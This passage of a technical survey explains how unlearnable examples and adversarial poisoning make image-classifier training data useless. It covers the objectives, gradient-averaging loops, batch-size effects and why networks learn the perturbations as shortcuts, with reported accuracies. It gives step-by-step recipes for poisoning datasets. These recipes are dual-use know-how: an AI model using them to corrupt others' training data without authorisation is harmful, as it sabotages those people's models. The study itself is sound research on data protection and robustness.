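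This is the max-min objective. Zhang and colleagues explain in the Bayes-error paper that a network that can't fit its training data hasn't learned much from it. But large networks can fit almost any training set. The ResNet-18 labelled 99.99% of its perturbed images correctly, even though they were designed to raise the loss. If the inner minimum is close to zero for every δ in the ball, the outer maximization can barely increase it. As with min-min, the useful patterns come from approximating the objective, not from solving it exactly.

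One approximation alternates between adjusting the model to lower the loss and adjusting δ to raise it. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) applies this to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. It measures image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. A model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 3.83. Random noise of up to 16/255 raised this to 31.50, and the optimised noise raised it to 56.52. The experiment doesn't test whether a classifier would use the optimised noise to predict labels.

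Fowl and colleagues drop the alternation. They train a surrogate on clean images for 40 passes, fix its parameters at θ°, and solve

max over δ of Σ L(f_θ°(x_i + δ_i), y_i).

The objective is the ordinary one for making adversarial examples. The method, called adversarial poisoning, takes 250 steps per image and publishes each result with its original label. "Poisoning" is the usual word in computer security for tampering with training data.

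Their targeted version names the wrong answer. A function g assigns every label a different one, with no two labels sharing a target, and the steps lower the loss on g(y):

min over δ of Σ L(f_θ°(x_i + δ_i), g(y_i)).

For CIFAR-10, g moves each label three places along the class list, so the perturbations push photographs of cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". Although this objective minimises a loss, *SoK* classes it as error-maximising, because lowering the loss on a wrong label raises it on the correct one.

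With a fixed surrogate, each image's perturbation is independent of the others, so a website could perturb new photographs as users upload them. However, someone must first train the surrogate on clean, labelled images. Fowl and colleagues criticise the alternating method for needing the whole training set at once. This is fair for sample-wise noise, but Huang and colleagues compute their class patterns from a fifth of the images and apply them to the rest.

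### How can opposite objectives have the same effect?

Huang and colleagues choose perturbations that lower the loss on the correct label, while Fowl and colleagues choose ones that raise it. Both kinds of perturbation predict the label in the training set, and networks trained on either kind of data fail on clean photographs.

When the targeted method pushes a photograph of a cat towards "frog", a person still sees a cat, but the pixels now contain faint features that the surrogate associates with frogs. The published label is still "cat", so a new network that trains on many such images can learn that these frog features indicate a cat. Because g gives every class its own target, the added frog features identify cats as reliably as cat features would. A network that has learned this tends to classify clean photographs of frogs as cats.

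Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation. Networks trained on the targeted data confused the same pairs of classes that the perturbations had linked. The researchers then relabelled the untargeted data with the surrogate's predictions for the perturbed images, so that a dog pushed towards "cat" was now labelled "cat". Clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the images had contained useful features under the wrong labels.

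Fowl and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate's answers alone carry enough information to train a network. As a control, they trained one on perturbed photographs of house numbers, also labelled with the surrogate's CIFAR-10 answers. It reached only 30.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so most of the benefit came from the CIFAR-10 images themselves. In another experiment, they relabelled the targeted data and then removed every photograph of a cat. The network still learned to recognise clean cats, from images of another class that the perturbations had pushed towards "cat".

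Results with an adversarially trained surrogate give further support. Adversarial training, which trains a network on freshly made adversarial examples, makes the network depend less on features that a small perturbation can change. When Fowl and colleagues used such a surrogate to compute perturbations, a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data still reached 81.79% accuracy on clean data. A surrogate that makes little use of faint features evidently produces perturbations that contain few of them.

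This explanation also accounts for accuracies below chance. A network that had learned nothing about the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time. An accuracy of 6.25% requires systematic errors, such as classifying frogs as cats. With error-minimising noise, accuracy stays above 10%. The network seems to learn little about the photographs from data with that noise, whereas it learns false associations from error-maximising patterns.

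Error-maximising and error-minimising noise therefore need surrogates at different stages of training. Error-maximising noise adds real features of another class to an image, and only a trained surrogate can provide them. For error-minimising noise, a trained surrogate would provide features of the image's own class, which agree with its label, so an almost untrained surrogate that responds to arbitrary patterns is more useful.

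Without a target, the steps push an image towards whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. This works well with ten classes but much less well with ImageNet's thousand classes. Fowl and colleagues measured the following clean accuracies after training a ResNet-18 on each version of the data.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
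| Targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted steps push images of many classes towards the same few wrong labels. If the photographs of fifty classes all gain ostrich features, those features are of little use for predicting which of the fifty labels is correct, so a network is less likely to rely on them. The untargeted results also vary with the starting values of δ, and Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that their figures come from one of their better datasets, so the 6.25% is closer to a best case than an average.

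An objective can also make data hard to learn from without planting a pattern. Zhang and colleagues, in the Bayes-error paper, try to increase the error that even the best possible classifier would make. They estimate the probability of each label at an image from the labels of nearby images, then move the images to reduce the highest of these probabilities. In a two-class example, most points moved towards the other class, which made the classes overlap. If the steps are small enough, the method provably never reduces the estimated error. But this guarantee applies to the perturbed images. People will use the network on clean images, where the classes overlap no more than before, so the guarantee doesn't directly limit accuracy there.

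### Comparing the noise types

In 2021, Huang and colleagues compared random, error-maximising and error-minimising noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed by at most 8/255. They drew the random noise uniformly from the permitted range. For sample-wise error-maximising noise, they took 20 steps per image against a trained ResNet-18. For the class-wise version, they used Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method for universal perturbations. Without noise, clean accuracy was about 95%.

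| Noise | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Little effect | Effective mainly after the 15th pass |
| Error-maximising | Little effect | Effective mainly after the 15th pass; accuracy peaks at 50% |
| Error-minimising | 19.93% | 16.42% |

Random noise is not optimized for any objective, so it can show the effect of sharing a pattern within a class separately from the effect of the objective. Noise drawn separately for each image contains no information about the label, and the network learns from the photographs. If all the images of a class share the same noise, the noise identifies the class perfectly, and the network eventually relies on it.

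Early stopping defeats the class-wise random noise because the network learns a good deal about the photographs before it comes to rely on the noise. Someone with a few clean labelled images can tell when to stop by tracking accuracy on them. Early stopping recovers at most 50% accuracy against the class-wise error-maximising noise.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether each class pattern could control the trained network's prediction. They added the pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class to a clean test image and counted how often the network predicted that class. Success on this test is a more direct sign of reliance than low clean accuracy. Error-maximising patterns succeeded more than 75% of the time when only 20% of the training images had carried them. Random and error-minimising patterns did as well only when at least 80% of the training images had carried them. Huang and colleagues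 suggest that images with a high loss make the network focus more on the noise.

In Fowl and colleagues' results from the same year, the effect of sample-wise error-maximising noise depended heavily on the number of steps used to compute it. A ResNet-18 still reached 76.35% accuracy with one large step per image, but only 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. In their own test of sample-wise error-minimising noise, it reached 19.85%. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps, which is between one and 50. Fowl and colleagues also applied standard augmentations such as cropping to the images while computing the noise, but leaving this out made little difference (6.96% against 6.17%, with a different optimiser).

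Fowl and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes, and *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) found that their perturbations do less damage when the network trains for fewer passes. Early stopping may therefore recover some accuracy here too, and a single figure from the end of training can overstate how well such data prevents a careful user from training an accurate network.

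In 2026, *SoK* repeated the comparison with current training settings. The clean accuracies for a ResNet-18 were:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.50% | 70.86% | 63.42% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 20.61% | 9.07% | 17.70% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 13.27% | 3.84% | 47.26% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 9.10% | 7.05% | 6.38% |

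The 2021 results on CIFAR-10 have replicated well. Three groups have now measured accuracies between 19.85% and 20.61% with sample-wise error-minimising noise. Adversarial poisoning still gives the lowest accuracy, 9.10%, though this is no longer clearly below chance.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues reported 2.70% for class-wise noise on a 100-class subset, but *SoK* later found 47.26%. The two experiments used different classes, and *SoK* used only a fifth of the images to save time. *SoK* notes that class-wise noise needs enough perturbed ImageNet images to work, so the amount of data is a likely cause of the difference, but the published comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Adversarial poisoning and sample-wise noise remained effective under *SoK*'s conditions.

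## How is one patch computed from many images?

A class pattern has to lower the loss on thousands of photographs, but a change that lowers it on one can raise it on another. Designers usually handle this by computing a gradient for each photograph, averaging the gradients, and moving the pattern in the direction opposite the average.

### Averaging gradients

Suppose n images share one perturbation δ, and the surrogate's parameters stay fixed. The mean loss is

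J(δ) = (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i + δ), y_i).

Increasing one entry of δ by a tiny amount increases the matching pixel value in every image by the same amount. The effect on the loss of image i is the slope for that pixel value in the ordinary input gradient ∇ₓL, taken at the perturbed image x_i + δ. Call this gradient g_i. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∇J(δ) = (1/n)(g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_n).

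The gradient of the mean loss is the mean of the images' gradients. This gradient is valid only at the current δ, so the designer has to recompute it after every step. Where clipping to the pixel range holds a value in an image at 1, a small change in δ has no effect, so a program that differentiates through the clip sets that image's gradient to zero there.

In *Solve for a Universal Perturbation*, a programming tutorial from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, δ is a single array with the shape of one image, and the software adds it to every image in the batch. The gradient of the batch's mean loss with respect to δ is therefore the average of the per-image gradients, so the averaging needs no separate code.

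With class-wise patterns, each image contains only the pattern of its own label, so only ships affect the gradient for the ship pattern:

∇J(δ_c) = (1/n) Σ g_i, summed over the images with label c.

This is the mean gradient of the class multiplied by the class's share of the images. The multiplier doesn't affect a sign step, but a step proportional to the gradient would move a rare class's pattern more slowly. Dividing by the number of images in the class corrects this.

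Averaging within classes also means averaging over fewer images. A random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 13 of each class. A CIFAR-100 batch of the same size contains about 1.3 of each class on average, and about 28% of batches contain no image of a given class. To average over several images per class with 100 classes, a designer needs larger batches or has to draw each batch from a few classes.

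A linear classifier shows why gradients agree better within a class than across classes. Let the score of class k be w_k·x + b_k, where w_k holds one weight per pixel value and b_k is a constant. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for image i is

g_i = Σ p_ik·w_k − w_(y_i),

where the sum runs over the classes and p_ik is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The photograph affects this gradient only through the probabilities. An almost untrained classifier gives every class about the same probability, so all ships have nearly the same gradient, and the average of a few ships is as good as the average of thousands.

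If all classes share one δ, it shifts the score of class k by w_k·δ on every image, which is the same as changing b_k. Training has already set the b_k to minimize the mean loss, so no δ can lower it further, and the gradients at δ = 0 average to zero. An attacker can still raise the loss by moving away from this minimum. In deep networks the gradient also depends on the photograph, so the gradients for different ship images vary more than they do in this linear model.

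### A patch in a random place

If the patch is in a different place in each image, its top left pixel covers a different part of each image, so the designer has to map the gradients back to the patch's own coordinates before averaging them.

In a small example, each image is a row of four pixels and the patch is two pixels wide. In the first image, the patch covers pixels 1 and 2, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2). In the second, it covers pixels 3 and 4, and the gradient is (0.3, 0, 0.6, −0.3). Keeping only the covered part of each gradient gives (0.4, −0.1) and (0.6, −0.3), whose mean is (0.5, −0.2). Averaging the full gradients first would give (0.35, −0.05, 0.3, −0.05), which mixes gradient values for the patch and the background.

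The same cut works whether the patch is added to the pixels or replaces them, because in both cases a small change to a patch value changes the covered pixel by the same amount. The slopes will differ between the two cases because the resulting images differ.

Other changes to the patch work similarly. If the program dims the patch to 80% brightness before placing it, it multiplies the gradient by 0.8 when passing it back to the patch. If it rotates the patch, each image pixel it covers becomes a weighted mixture of several patch pixels, and the program divides that pixel's gradient among them using the same weights.

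Expectation over transformations (EOT) is the general form of this method. The designer chooses a range of positions, angles, sizes or brightness levels and minimises

E[L(f(T(x, p)), y)],

where p is the patch, T inserts it into the image with randomly drawn settings, and E is the average over both the images and the draws. As long as the draws don't depend on p, the gradient of this average is again the average of the gradients. Brown and colleagues optimised their toaster sticker over random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work wherever someone put it down. Their objective raised the probability of the wrong label "toaster", but the averaging is the same.

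Random draws make the gradients more variable. Suppose the designer uses B images and K placements of the patch in each. The variance of the mean gradient at a pixel is then

σ_x²/B + σ_T²/(BK),

where σ_x² is the variance between images and σ_T² the variance between placements in the same image. More placements reduce only the second term. For a fixed number BK of gradient computations, it is therefore best to use as many images as possible with one placement each.

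To make their faint patches, Huang and colleagues choose a random region of each training image at each perturbation step and perturb it. In their published code, the placement function in *toolbox.py* writes the patch into an array of zeros and returns the array with the coordinates of the patch's edges. The program uses those coordinates to cut out the same region afterwards. The function chooses among 576 positions for an 8 × 8 patch in a CIFAR-10 image and 256 for a 16 × 16 one.

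### The loop

For a single patch p that should lower the loss on images of one class, the procedure is:

```
p = 0, or small random values
repeat:
    sample a batch of B images of the class
    for each image i in the batch:
        draw a position t_i
        insert p into image i at t_i and clip to the pixel range
        compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels
        g_i = the part of that gradient at t_i
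    g = (g_1 + ... + g_B) / B
    p = p − α·sign(g)
    p = Π(p)
until the loss stops falling
```

Here Π is the projection onto the l_p ball. For ten class patterns, the program keeps ten arrays and computes a separate mean for each label. If the surrogate is also being trained, the program updates it between passes of this loop.

### An example with four images

The shared step can change depending on whether the program averages the gradients before or after taking their signs. Suppose four images share a pattern of two pixel values. The second column of the table gives each image's gradient, and the third gives the step computed from that image alone. The last two columns give the approximate change in each image's loss for two possible shared steps.

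| Image | Gradient | Own signed step | Loss change after (−α, +α) | Loss change after (+0.5α, +0.5α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −0.1) | (−α, +α) | −1.0α | +0.4α |
| 2 | (−0.2, −0.3) | (+α, +α) | −0.1α | −0.25α |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.1) | (+α, −α) | +0.3α | −0.05α |
| 4 | (−0.2, −0.1) | (+α, +α) | +0.1α | −0.15α |
| Mean | (0.075, −0.1) | (+0.5α, +0.5α) | −0.175α | −0.0125α |

The mean gradient is (0.075, −0.1), so the signed descent step is (−α, +α). Averaging the four signed steps instead gives (+0.5α, +0.5α), which moves the first pixel in the opposite direction.

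The mean gradient weights each image by the size of its slopes, so the 0.9 of image 1 outweighs the three slopes of −0.2. Averaging the signs is a majority vote at each pixel, so the three negative slopes outweigh the positive one. The mean gradient lowers the mean loss fourteen times as much as the vote does, although half of that difference is due to its larger step. The vote lowers the loss on three of the four images, while the mean gradient lowers it on two. A designer who cares about how many images the surrogate classifies correctly might reasonably prefer the vote.

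With cross-entropy, the size of an image's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the correct label. Other things being equal, an image with a probability of 0.1 has 90 times the weight of one with 0.99. This suits a designer who lowers the loss, because most of the weight goes to photographs that the classifier still does badly on, even with the pattern. But a mislabelled photograph can also get a large weight and keep it, whereas a vote limits its influence.

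An attacker who raises the loss has the opposite problem, because most of the weight goes to images that the network already misclassifies. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) caps each image's loss to keep single images from dominating. With a cap of 9, which the paper uses for an earlier method, an image stops contributing once the probability of its correct label falls below about 0.0001. Such a cap would hurt a designer who lowers the loss, because it would exclude the images that most need the pattern.

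### One image at a time

The first algorithm for universal perturbations didn't average gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with δ = 0 and go through the images one by one. If the current δ already changes the label that the network gives to an image, they skip it. Otherwise they look for the smallest extra change, in the l_2 norm, that moves the perturbed image across the boundary to another label. They add this change to δ and project:

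δ ← Π(δ + Δ_i).

A change computed for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the method makes several passes over the images and stops once δ fools a chosen share of them. The order of the images affects the result. Five shuffles of the same images gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, an image network. These looked similar in style but were nearly at right angles to one another, with the cosine of the angle between any two at most 0.1.

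The method can work with relatively few images. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from 10,000 photographs changed the label of 80.8% of those photographs and 78.9% of new ones, so it had hardly overfitted. A pattern computed from 500 photographs, about one for every two classes, changed the label of more than 30% of new images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also used 500 images and raised the fooling ratio, the share of new images whose label changes, by 12.1% on average compared with the best earlier method.

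Huang and colleagues also accumulate a class pattern over the images of the class, but each image contributes one small signed step rather than the whole change needed to alter its label. Their printed algorithm takes a step for one image, clips the pattern and moves on to the next image.

Their code processes images in batches, and *toolbox.py* takes the sign of the gradient separately for each image. Every image therefore counts equally at each pixel, as in the majority vote. The file doesn't contain the step that merges the results into one pattern per class, so it doesn't show whether the program averages them within a batch.

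The rule for merging steps from different images could make a large difference to the pattern. Huang and colleagues compute each CIFAR-10 class pattern from about 1,000 images, with steps of 0.8 brightness levels and a bound of eight levels. Suppose that the step raises a certain pixel value for 55% of the images and lowers it for 45%. If the program applied the steps one at a time, the value would rise by 0.08 levels per image on average, reach the bound after about 100 images, and move back and forth near it for the remaining 900. If the program instead averaged each class's steps within batches of 128 images from all ten classes, the value would rise by about six levels over the whole pass and fluctuate much less. These figures assume that the percentages stay the same as the pattern grows, which they won't do exactly.

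Clipping at bright pixels also affects the shared pattern. If the pattern adds 0.03 to a pixel value of 0.98, the file first clips the sum to 1 and then moves it up or down by 0.003. The change it returns for that image is at most 0.023, even when the gradient points towards a brighter pixel. If the merging step uses these changes unadjusted, bright photographs will lower the shared pattern's values at such pixels.

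A designer can also train a second network to produce the pattern. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) divides the published methods into those that update the perturbation directly and those that train such a generator. Methods in the second group still compute the loss on many images, but they use the averaged gradient to update the generator's parameters, which jointly determine all the pixels of the pattern.

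### Batch size

The mean gradient of a random batch is an estimate of the mean over all images. If the slopes at some pixel have standard deviation σ across the images, the estimate has a standard error of

σ/√B.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many images. If the true mean slope is 0.1, σ is 1 and the errors are roughly normal, a batch of 10 images gives the wrong sign about 38% of the time, a batch of 100 about 16% and a batch of 1,000 about 0.1%.

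These errors partly cancel over many steps, so small batches needn't be a problem. But the sign function can also cause an error that more steps won't remove. In the example with four images, the mean slope for the first pixel is positive, so the pixel value should fall. With batches of one image, three of the four possible batches raise it, and the average step is +0.5α. With batches of two, the three pairs that include image 1 lower it and the other three raise it, so the average is zero. Batches of three average −0.5α, and the full batch gives −α. Taking more steps with one-image batches would move the pixel further in the wrong direction.

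Gradients can also cancel because the loss really does slope in opposite directions for different images. If half the images have a slope of +1 at a pixel and the other half −1, the mean is zero, and no small change to that pixel lowers the mean loss. A larger batch doesn't help, because it only estimates the zero more precisely. A sign step would still move the pixel by the full α, in a direction set by sampling error, while a step proportional to the gradient would barely move it.

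Liu and colleagues studied how batch size affects universal perturbations for five trained networks. With small batches, successive gradients pointed in less similar directions, and the method used the sign function more often. The average fooling ratio rose with batch size at first but fell when the batches became too large. They explain the fall by analogy with model training, where some research has found that small batches lead to solutions that work better on new data. They think the noise from small batches keeps the pattern from fitting only the images and the model used to compute it.

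A simpler possible explanation for the fall is that larger batches mean fewer steps for a fixed number of passes through the data. Twenty passes through 10,000 images take 20,000 steps with batches of 10, 800 with batches of 250 and 200 with batches of 1,000. The comparison changed the number of steps along with the batch size, so it can't show which of them caused the fall.

### Stochastic gradient aggregation

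Liu and colleagues designed a method, stochastic gradient aggregation, that keeps the small batches but takes the sign less often. They illustrate the problem with the gradients of two successive batches, which at four pixels are

(−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01).

The attacker wants to raise the loss, so each step follows the sign of the gradient. The two steps add up to α·(0, 2, 2, 0), so the first and last pixels don't change, although they have the largest slopes. If the gradients are added first, they give (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), and a single signed step raises all four values. Taking a separate signed step for each batch is the majority vote again, with batches in place of images. Liu and colleagues call the resulting cancellation "gradient vanishing", a term that usually means gradients shrinking as they pass back through a network's layers.

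One update of their method goes as follows.

1. Take a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of δ.
2. Draw a small batch from the 250 images and compute its mean gradient with the temporary copy added. Store this gradient, then move the copy by one signed step and clip it.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Discard the temporary copy, add up the stored gradients, and move the original δ by one signed step.

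The temporary copy makes this different from computing one gradient for the large batch. Each stored gradient comes from a slightly different perturbation, so their sum reflects how the loss changes along a path ahead of δ, not just at δ.

For VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152, Liu and colleagues draw 100 small batches of 10 images per update. This takes 1,000 image gradients, whereas one plain step with the same large batch takes 250. They compared their method with plain batch averaging using the same number of updates, so their method used four times as much computation on these networks and twice as much on the other two.

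They computed each perturbation, with a bound of 10/255, from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. When the attacked network also supplied the gradients, the fooling ratio averaged 95.93% over the five networks, compared with 94.88% for the best earlier method and 82.46% for the original method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The largest gain over the best earlier method was on ResNet152, from 91.52% to 94.04%.

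Liu and colleagues took the earlier figures from the original papers, whose methods also differ in other ways, including the loss. We therefore can't attribute the gain of about one percentage point to pooling gradients alone. The comparison across batch sizes tests the sign problem more directly, and it supports their claim that very small batches work badly with frequent sign steps.

### When the model is also training

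Liu and colleagues attacked all five networks after training had finished. When a network is fixed, a step with the wrong sign moves the loss in the wrong direction. If the surrogate trains between patch updates, its weight updates and the patch updates can reinforce each other, so a wrong step may become useful. For example, if sampling error makes a pixel in the ship pattern brighter, the surrogate can learn to associate the brighter pixel with ships. Precise averaging may therefore matter less for unlearnable examples than for attacks on fixed models.

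An experiment by Huang and colleagues fits this idea. They computed class patterns from ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and added them to CIFAR-10 images of roughly corresponding classes, such as the zebra pattern to horses and the ox pattern to deer. Three networks trained on these images had accuracies of around 10% on clean images, although they learned some useful features during the first pass through the data. The average over zebras can't have been exactly the right gradient for horses, but the networks evidently learned to use the pattern anyway.

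Training can also make a pattern less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the VGG-F network for five more passes on photographs, half of which contained one of ten universal perturbations. Because the perturbations were unrelated to the labels, the network could lower its loss by becoming less sensitive to them. A newly computed perturbation then had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before the extra training. A designer who computes a pattern to raise the loss of a surrogate model while that model is being trained faces the same effect in every round.

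The choice between the mean and the vote also matters more as the surrogate learns the pattern. Late in training, the surrogate classifies most perturbed images correctly and confidently, so their gradients are tiny. These images have almost no weight in a mean gradient, and the remaining errors determine the step. The vote uses only the sign of each image's gradient, so an image that the surrogate assigns to the correct class with probability 0.999 counts as much as one it gets wrong. The vote may therefore keep strengthening features that already work for most of the class instead of making the different change that a few images still need. This could leave a higher error on the training images but also give the later network a more uniform pattern to learn.

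## Why does a classifier learn the perturbation instead of the image content?

In a perturbed training set, both the pattern and the photograph predict the label, so a network could lower its loss by learning either one. It mostly learns the pattern, which is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is meant for. Shortcuts also occur in ordinary photographs. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions networks that recognised cows by the grass behind them and failed once the grass was gone. Grass is easy to see, so it is more surprising that a network can find a change of eight brightness levels in a photograph whose own values vary far more.

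### Detecting a faint pattern

Suppose δ has the value +ε or −ε in each of d pixel values, and a linear filter computes the score δ·x. The filter matches the pattern, adding pixel values where δ is positive and subtracting them where it is negative. Adding δ to an image raises the score by

δ·δ = ε²d.

The photograph affects the score too. If the pixel values vary independently with standard deviation σ, the score varies from image to image with standard deviation

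εσ√d.

The signal grows with d but the variation grows only with √d, so their ratio is

ε√d/σ.

With ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.25, the change to a single value is about an eighth of its standard deviation. That is too little to notice, but the changes add up over many values.

| Perturbed area (three colours) | d | Ratio | Errors in telling images with the pattern from those without |
|---|---|---|---|
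| Whole 32 × 32 image | 3,072 | 7.0 | 0.03% |
| 16 × 16 patch | 768 | 3.5 | 4% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 192 | 1.7 | 19% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores, a threshold halfway between the two averages, and equal numbers of images with and without the pattern.

The calculation also assumes that the patch's location is known. Huang and colleagues placed their patches at random, and a filter that checks every location gets many chance responses. With 256 independent chance responses, as for the 16 × 16 patch, the largest averages about 2.8 standard deviations. With 576, as for the 8 × 8 patch, it averages about 3.1. A true response of 3.5 will often exceed the largest chance response, whereas one of 1.7 usually won't. This fits their finding that 16 × 16 patches worked and 8 × 8 patches mostly didn't, although a network can combine many filters.

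Real pixel values aren't independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. In the extreme case where all values rise and fall together, a pattern that brightens every pixel has a ratio of only ε/σ, about 0.13, however large the picture. A fine checkerboard does better than the formula predicts, because the contributions of similar neighbours cancel. If C is the covariance matrix of the pixel values, the best linear filter is C⁻¹δ rather than δ, and its ratio is

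√(δᵀC⁻¹δ),

which reduces to ε√d/σ when the values are independent. This filter gives most weight to combinations of pixels that vary little between photographs, such as differences between neighbours.

A filter can probably use the edges between quarters of the picture, because the colour jumps there at the same place in every photograph of a ship. A filter that only sums each quarter should do badly, because the ship tints are flat within each quarter. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could label all the tinted training images correctly, compared with 53.94% of the clean ones.

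### From detection to reliance

A network often uses a detectable pattern, though it doesn't have to, partly because of how training updates the weights. Every ship image has the same tints, so the tints' contributions to the weight updates add up from one batch to the next. The photographs themselves differ in angle, colour and background, so their contributions partly cancel.

Suppose the pattern alone raises the probability of the correct label from 0.1 to 0.999. Because gradients shrink as that probability rises, the image's influence on the weights falls by a factor of about 900. The network will then learn very slowly anything it hasn't already learned from the photographs. This informal argument suggests that the outcome depends on which feature the network learns first, which would fit the late effect of the random class-wise noise in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

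### Are the perturbations linearly separable?

A set of labelled perturbations is linearly separable if some linear classifier labels all of them correctly. Such a classifier has weights w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and the score w_k·δ + b_k is highest for the correct class for every perturbation δ in the set.

A linear classifier can always separate class-wise patterns if no two are identical. Setting its weights to w_k = δ_k and its biases to b_k = −‖δ_k‖_2²/2 gives the highest score to the class whose pattern is nearest to δ. Linear separability is not guaranteed for 50,000 sample-wise perturbations, because 3,072 weights per class are far too few to fit arbitrary labels on that many points.

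Yu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training two simple models on the perturbations alone, each with the label of its original image. The table gives the training accuracies.

| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |

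Two other methods also scored 100% with both models. The surrogates used ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and make a network's output piecewise linear, so these units might have caused the separability. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with smooth tanh units, the linear model still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of the perturbations.

These results show how sample-wise noise can act as a shortcut even though it has no single pattern per class. The perturbations of a class only have to lie on the same side of a boundary. Suppose three ships have the perturbations (0.03, 0.01), (0.02, −0.03) and (0.01, 0.02), and every frog's perturbation has a negative first value. The first value separates ships from frogs even though the ships' perturbations all differ. The second value acts like extra variation in the photograph.

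However, the linear separability of the perturbations doesn't depend on their size or on the photographs they are added to. Dividing every perturbation by 1,000 keeps the set separable, but rounding would then erase the perturbations from the saved images. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the perturbed images, training accuracy was 100% for sample-wise error-minimising noise but only 62.40% for adversarial poisoning. A linear classifier can separate the adversarial perturbations by class on their own, but it gains little from them once they are added to photographs. Since adversarial poisoning harms deep networks badly, these networks must be using the perturbations in some other way.

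### Separable patterns made without a surrogate

If separability causes the effect, a designer should be able to make patterns that are separable and nothing else. Yu and colleagues did this without a network, a gradient or even the photographs. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Assign each class a random corner of a 25-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class. The shape of the spread around the corner also differs between classes.
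3. Turn each of the point's 25 numbers into an 8 × 8 block of equal pixel values, arrange the blocks in a 5 × 5 grid, and crop it to 32 × 32 pixels.
4. Scale the result to an l_2 norm of at most √3,072 · 6/255, about 1.30, and add it to the image.

This takes under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise on the same machine. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 13.54% accuracy on clean images, down from 94.69%. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

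Later experiments found a somewhat weaker effect on CIFAR-10. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 25.75%, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reported 23.92%. In the same two papers, sample-wise error-minimising noise gave 24.56% and 24.82%, so the synthetic patterns did about as well as optimised noise.

Even simpler designs can work better. The random tints reduced clean accuracy to 10.32% in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments, and changing one pixel per class reduced it to 15.35%, although the pixel change isn't limited to eight levels.

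Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for the effect, but one of their own experiments contradicts this. When they drew a separate number for each pixel value instead of using blocks, the patterns still came from well-separated clusters, yet the trained networks kept a high accuracy on clean images. Training used random crops and flips, and a crop can shift the picture by a few pixels. After a shift of one pixel, fine noise no longer lines up with a filter that matched it, whereas most of an 8-pixel block still does. Fine noise can still work, since random noise without blocks gave 10.03% accuracy on clean images in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments. But there every image of a class had exactly the same noise, so the network had far less variation to learn.

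Removing the separable part gives more direct evidence than fitting it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images and computed an orthonormal basis Q for the space spanned by its ten weight vectors. They then removed that part of every image,

x ← x − QQᵀx,

and trained a new ResNet-18 on the result. With the tints, clean accuracy rose from 10.32% to 86.87%, so most of the harm had come through ten linear directions. With sample-wise error-minimising noise it rose from 24.56% to 65.17%, but with adversarial poisoning only from 7.96% to 14.74%.

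### A pattern that a linear classifier can't read

Autoregressive perturbations show most clearly that perturbations don't have to be linearly separable for a classifier to learn them instead of the image content. A sliding window computes each pixel value of the perturbation from its neighbours, using a rule that depends on the class. Perturbations for two images of the same class therefore share a rule but have different values. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier labelled only 39.58% of these perturbations correctly, a lower share than for clean photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images was only 13.77% accurate on clean images.

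An example with two pixel values shows how a network can distinguish perturbations that are not linearly separable. Suppose the values have opposite signs for ships, (0.03, −0.03) or (−0.03, 0.03), and the same sign for frogs, (0.03, 0.03) or (−0.03, −0.03). Both classes average to zero, and no straight line separates them. But the sum is 0 for every ship and ±0.06 for every frog, so a network can tell them apart by computing the absolute value of the sum.

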